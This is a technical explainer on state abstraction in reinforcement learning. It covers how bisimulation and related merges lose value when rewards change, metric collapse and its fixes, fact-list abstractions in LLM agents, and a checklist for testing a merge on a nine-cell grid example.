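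An agent that sees only columns has to take the same action throughout a column. If it moves down to reach the blue row, it keeps moving down, leaves the row again and earns 1 in total. No other rule with one fixed action per column does better, so the loss is 9 out of a possible 10. Choosing directions at random would earn 3.2. Planning doesn't help, because with equal weights every action in every column has the same abstract value, 3.3, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

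No merge is safe for every reward function. Suppose s and t are any two merged states, and a and b are two actions. Every action earns a reward of 1 in every state, except that only a earns it in s, only b earns it in t, and the other actions in those states earn 0. An agent that can tell s from t can earn 1 at every step. An agent that must choose the same action in both loses at least 1 in total reward from at least one of these starting states.

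Sampling tasks in advance protects only against changes that are common enough to appear in the sample. If the blue task makes up one task in a thousand, a sample of 300 tasks misses it 74 per cent of the time. The average loss per task would then be only 0.009, but an agent that met the blue task would lose nearly everything.

### What happens when there is no reward

If every reward is the same, for example zero, bisimulation merges all states. The splitting algorithm starts with all states in one group, and every action keeps the agent in that group, so the algorithm finds nothing to split.

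The version of the bisimulation metric that follows one policy can collapse even when the task does contain a reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that no two states are further apart than

(the largest difference in expected reward under π)/(1 − γ).

If a policy has never found the reward, all states are therefore at distance zero from each other, however different they are. This is correct in the sense that they all have the same value under that policy. But an encoder that learns this distance gives every image the same code, and a policy whose only input is that code acts the same way everywhere, which may keep it from ever finding the reward.

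They also show that, with deterministic transitions, the average distance between two states the agent visits equals the average difference in their rewards, divided by 1 − γ. This is because each distance equals the reward difference plus γ times the distance between the next two states, and in the long run the next states are as far apart on average as the current ones. Suppose an agent earns 1 on one step in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Two randomly chosen steps then differ in reward 0.2 per cent of the time, so with γ = 0.99 the average distance is 0.2. If the agent earns 1 on half its steps, the average distance is 50.

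Codes can also grow without limit, because the network that predicts the next code may place its predictions further and further apart. This happened to DBC on a version of Cart Pole that gave a reward only when the pole was within 1 per cent of the usual range of angles. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent it by capping the length of each code at half the largest distance the rewards allow. They also counter collapse by adding a reward for reaching states that the agent predicts badly, and by training the codes so that the action taken between two states can be inferred from them.

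The cap alone was enough on the sparse Cart Pole task without noise. On Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill, every method without the added reward stayed near zero, and DBC with the added reward but no cap was unstable. The added reward helps the agent both tell states apart and explore, so these results do not show how much of the gain came from preventing collapse.

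Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, report that earlier repairs remain unstable. They replace the true rewards in the distance with random draws from a learned reward predictor, whose spread cannot fall below a set minimum. Two draws usually differ even where every true reward is zero, so the distance stays positive. However, if the predictor gives the same average and spread everywhere, this adds the same amount to every distance, which keeps the codes apart but does not show which states differ. The distances are informative only if predictions differ between states. The predictor learns the discounted reward over several steps, so it can tell states shortly before a reward from those further away.

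Using predicted rewards worked better than using the true ones on most of the three simulated robot-arm tasks with images. Liang and colleagues also used the distance to compute an exploration bonus, which improved performance further. Their maze experiments test only the bonus, because the maze agent receives its position directly and trains no encoder.

### What the alternatives keep

A designer who knows which rewards may come later can require merged states to match on all of them. For the nine-cell grid, that means comparing two numbers for each move, one for the right-hand column and one for blue. The resulting grouping is valid for every weighted sum of the two rewards, but all nine cells stay separate. Allowing up and down to be swapped when comparing cells would let the top and bottom rows merge, leaving six groups.

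Successor features store the expected discounted number of visits to each group under a given policy. For an agent that always moves right from the left-hand column, the discounted number of arrivals is 1 in the middle column and 9 in the right-hand one. If each arrival gives a reward of x in the middle column and y in the right-hand one, the policy's value is x + 9y, so the agent can evaluate it under a new reward without relearning. But no choice of x and y can represent a reward for blue cells.

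According to *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022), reusing successor features in this way speeds up learning only if the new task's best policy resembles the old ones. Lehnert and Littman instead use successor features to learn which states to merge. They prove that all merged states are bisimilar if the group alone determines each state's expected rewards and successor features for a single policy. The agent can then reuse the groups in a task with different transitions and rewards, provided the same states still behave alike. Their method adds no groups to the three columns, but it does not help with the blue task.

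Vereecken and colleagues describe rewards through outcomes, events that tasks have in common. In their example, stepping onto a green tile gives a reward of 10 in two tasks, while a red tile gives -10 in one and -1 in the other. The tasks share the outcomes "green" and "red" and differ only in their weights. Two states match if every sequence of actions produces the same expected outcomes, even if the states are in different tasks. A designer can include outcomes that don't affect the reward in any current task, such as reaching a blue cell, by giving them a weight of zero.

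One test covered all 660 tasks that fit a grid of six cells with one goal and up to two obstacles. Matching sorted their 2,544 states into 370 groups, and most of the merging joined tasks that differed only in where the agent starts. The full comparison used 5,460 action sequences per state, a number that roughly quadruples with each extra step. Comparing only sequences of up to three actions gave 217 groups, but these no longer guarantee an optimal policy.

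Matching states on action sequences ignores what an agent can gain by observing each state before choosing its next action, a weakness described in the section on bisimulation. Vereecken and colleagues give an example in which a policy carried over between matching states earns 1 when 2 was possible. Their guarantee therefore covers only tasks where a fixed sequence of actions does as well as reacting to each state, which includes all deterministic tasks.

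The agent can also start with a coarse merge and split a group when its states turn out to differ. This adds groups only when a task needs them, but the agent has to lose some reward before it splits a group. It also needs a record of the original states, because the encoder's output doesn't contain the information it dropped.

| Method | Groups in the nine-cell grid | Blue task | Main requirement |
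|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation for the first reward | 3 | Fails | None beyond the first task |
| Bisimulation for both rewards | 9 | Optimal | A list of future rewards |
| Merge learned with successor features | 3 | Fails | Future tasks keep the same states alike |
| Outcomes, including blue | 9 | Optimal | A list of outcomes, and tasks that a fixed plan can solve |
| Splitting on evidence | 3, then 9 | Optimal after splitting | Stored states and some lost reward |

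### States written as lists of facts

Some agents that use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to generate text, keep a written summary of their situation. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2026) treats such a summary as a state abstraction. An abstract state is the set of facts that are true, such as "the goal is at this position", and states with the same facts belong to the same group. After each episode, the agent asks the LLM for new facts that would have improved its predictions. It then plans by having the LLM simulate several moves ahead, given the facts, the current observation and the recent history.

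Leaving out a fact merges the states where it is true with those where it is false. Suppose an agent crossing a frozen lake can reach the goal in two steps over a certain tile, or in four steps by a detour. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The short route is worth 0.9 if the tile is ice and nothing if it is a hole, while the detour is worth 0.73 either way. If the state omits what the tile is, the agent can't tell the two cases apart. When the tile is a hole, an agent that assumes ice falls in every time and loses the 0.73 it would have gotten from the detour.

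Holt and colleagues bound the value loss by

2ε_sim/(1 − γ) + ε_plan,

where ε_sim is the largest one-step error that the merge causes and ε_plan is the planner's own error. The bound assumes that the agent knows the abstract MDP exactly, and a learned model adds a further error that can grow with 1/(1 − γ)². If the two lakes are equally likely, the merged model values the tile at 0.5 when it is worth 1 or 0, an error of 0.45 after discounting. The first term is then 9, although no policy can earn more than 1, so a single missing fact is enough to make the bound useless. Holt and colleagues offer it only as motivation and do not estimate its terms.

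The table gives the total reward over 300 steps on a small frozen lake, a crafting game and household tasks from ALFWorld, where the figure is an average over three tasks.

| Agent | Frozen lake | Crafting | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and lookahead | 31.8 | 150.3 | 21.2 |
| Facts only | 20.2 | 149.7 | 10.3 |
| Lookahead only (Tree-of-Thought) | −56.2 | 51.4 | 3.0 |
| Neither (ReAct) | −265.2 | 92.0 | 12.6 |

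Facts made the largest difference on the lake, where the agent learns where the holes are by falling into them. The full agent scored higher there than the agent with facts alone, but this lead is uncertain because the full agent's score has a margin of error of about 20. On the household tasks, the agent with facts but no lookahead did slightly worse than the agent with neither.

After each episode, the agent replays it and keeps a new fact only if the fact improves the LLM's predictions. The list of facts therefore covers only those differences between states that have already affected an episode. When the list grows too long for the LLM's input, the agent drops some facts, which again merges the states that those facts told apart.

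### A checklist

The table shows the results of five checks on the three-column merge, using equal weights and both rewards. For each statistic, it gives the largest value over all groups and actions.

| Check | Statistic | First task | Blue task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Gap between average rewards within a group | 0 | 1 |
| Next groups | Total difference in next-group frequencies within a group | 0 | 0 |
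| Q-values | Gap between Q* values within a group | 0 | 1 |
| Bellman residual | Change in the merged Q-value after one update on the ground states | 0 | 0.67 |
| New reward | Value with the merge / without it, from the top left | 9 / 9 | 1 / 10 |

Comparing rewards and next groups requires no solved task. Lehnert and Littman prove that if the groups predict each state's reward to within ε_r and its next group to within ε_p, the value of every policy over groups is predictable to within

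(ε_r + γε_p‖v‖)/(1 − γ),

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector of group values. On the blue task, the average reward is off by up to 0.67 and the next groups are exact, so the limit is 6.7. An agent that starts on the blue row and always moves left reaches it, because it earns 10 while the merged model predicts 3.3.

Sampling noise can look like a real difference between states. For rewards between 0 and 1, an average over 100 tries may be off by up to 0.14 at the 95 per cent confidence level. Detecting a gap of 0.1 between two states' average rewards takes about 740 tries of the action in each state. Testing every state this way could use up the experience that the merge was meant to save, so it makes sense to test a few states from each group, starting with those that look least alike.

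The gap in Q-values within a group bounds the loss directly, but measuring it requires estimates for individual states. It is best to compare Q-values separately for each action, because V* is 10 in all nine cells of the blue task and comparing V* would miss the problem. The designer should also check whether the best action changes within a group. A large gap does no harm if one action is best throughout, but here a gap of 1 causes a loss of 9 because the agent repeats its mistake at every step.

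The Bellman residual tests the solution that the agent will use. The test for choosing between two abstractions compares this residual with a threshold for sampling error. On the blue task, the loss bound from the residual is 2 × 0.67/0.1 ≈ 13, which is more than any policy can earn, so it cannot rule out a total loss.

None of these checks covers a reward that the designer has not specified. The measure of missing information that Freed and colleagues use does not cover one either, and it is zero for the three columns and the first reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding what seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has not met.

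The last check therefore keeps φ fixed, changes the reward and trains one agent with the merge and one without. Before training either agent, the designer can label logged data with the new reward and measure how much of the variation in that reward the group and action explain. For the blue task, with all cells and actions equally common, they explain none of it, so the designer can reject the merge without training an agent. The new rewards should cover features that people care about but the current task doesn't use, such as colour in the grid or the pattern on a mug.
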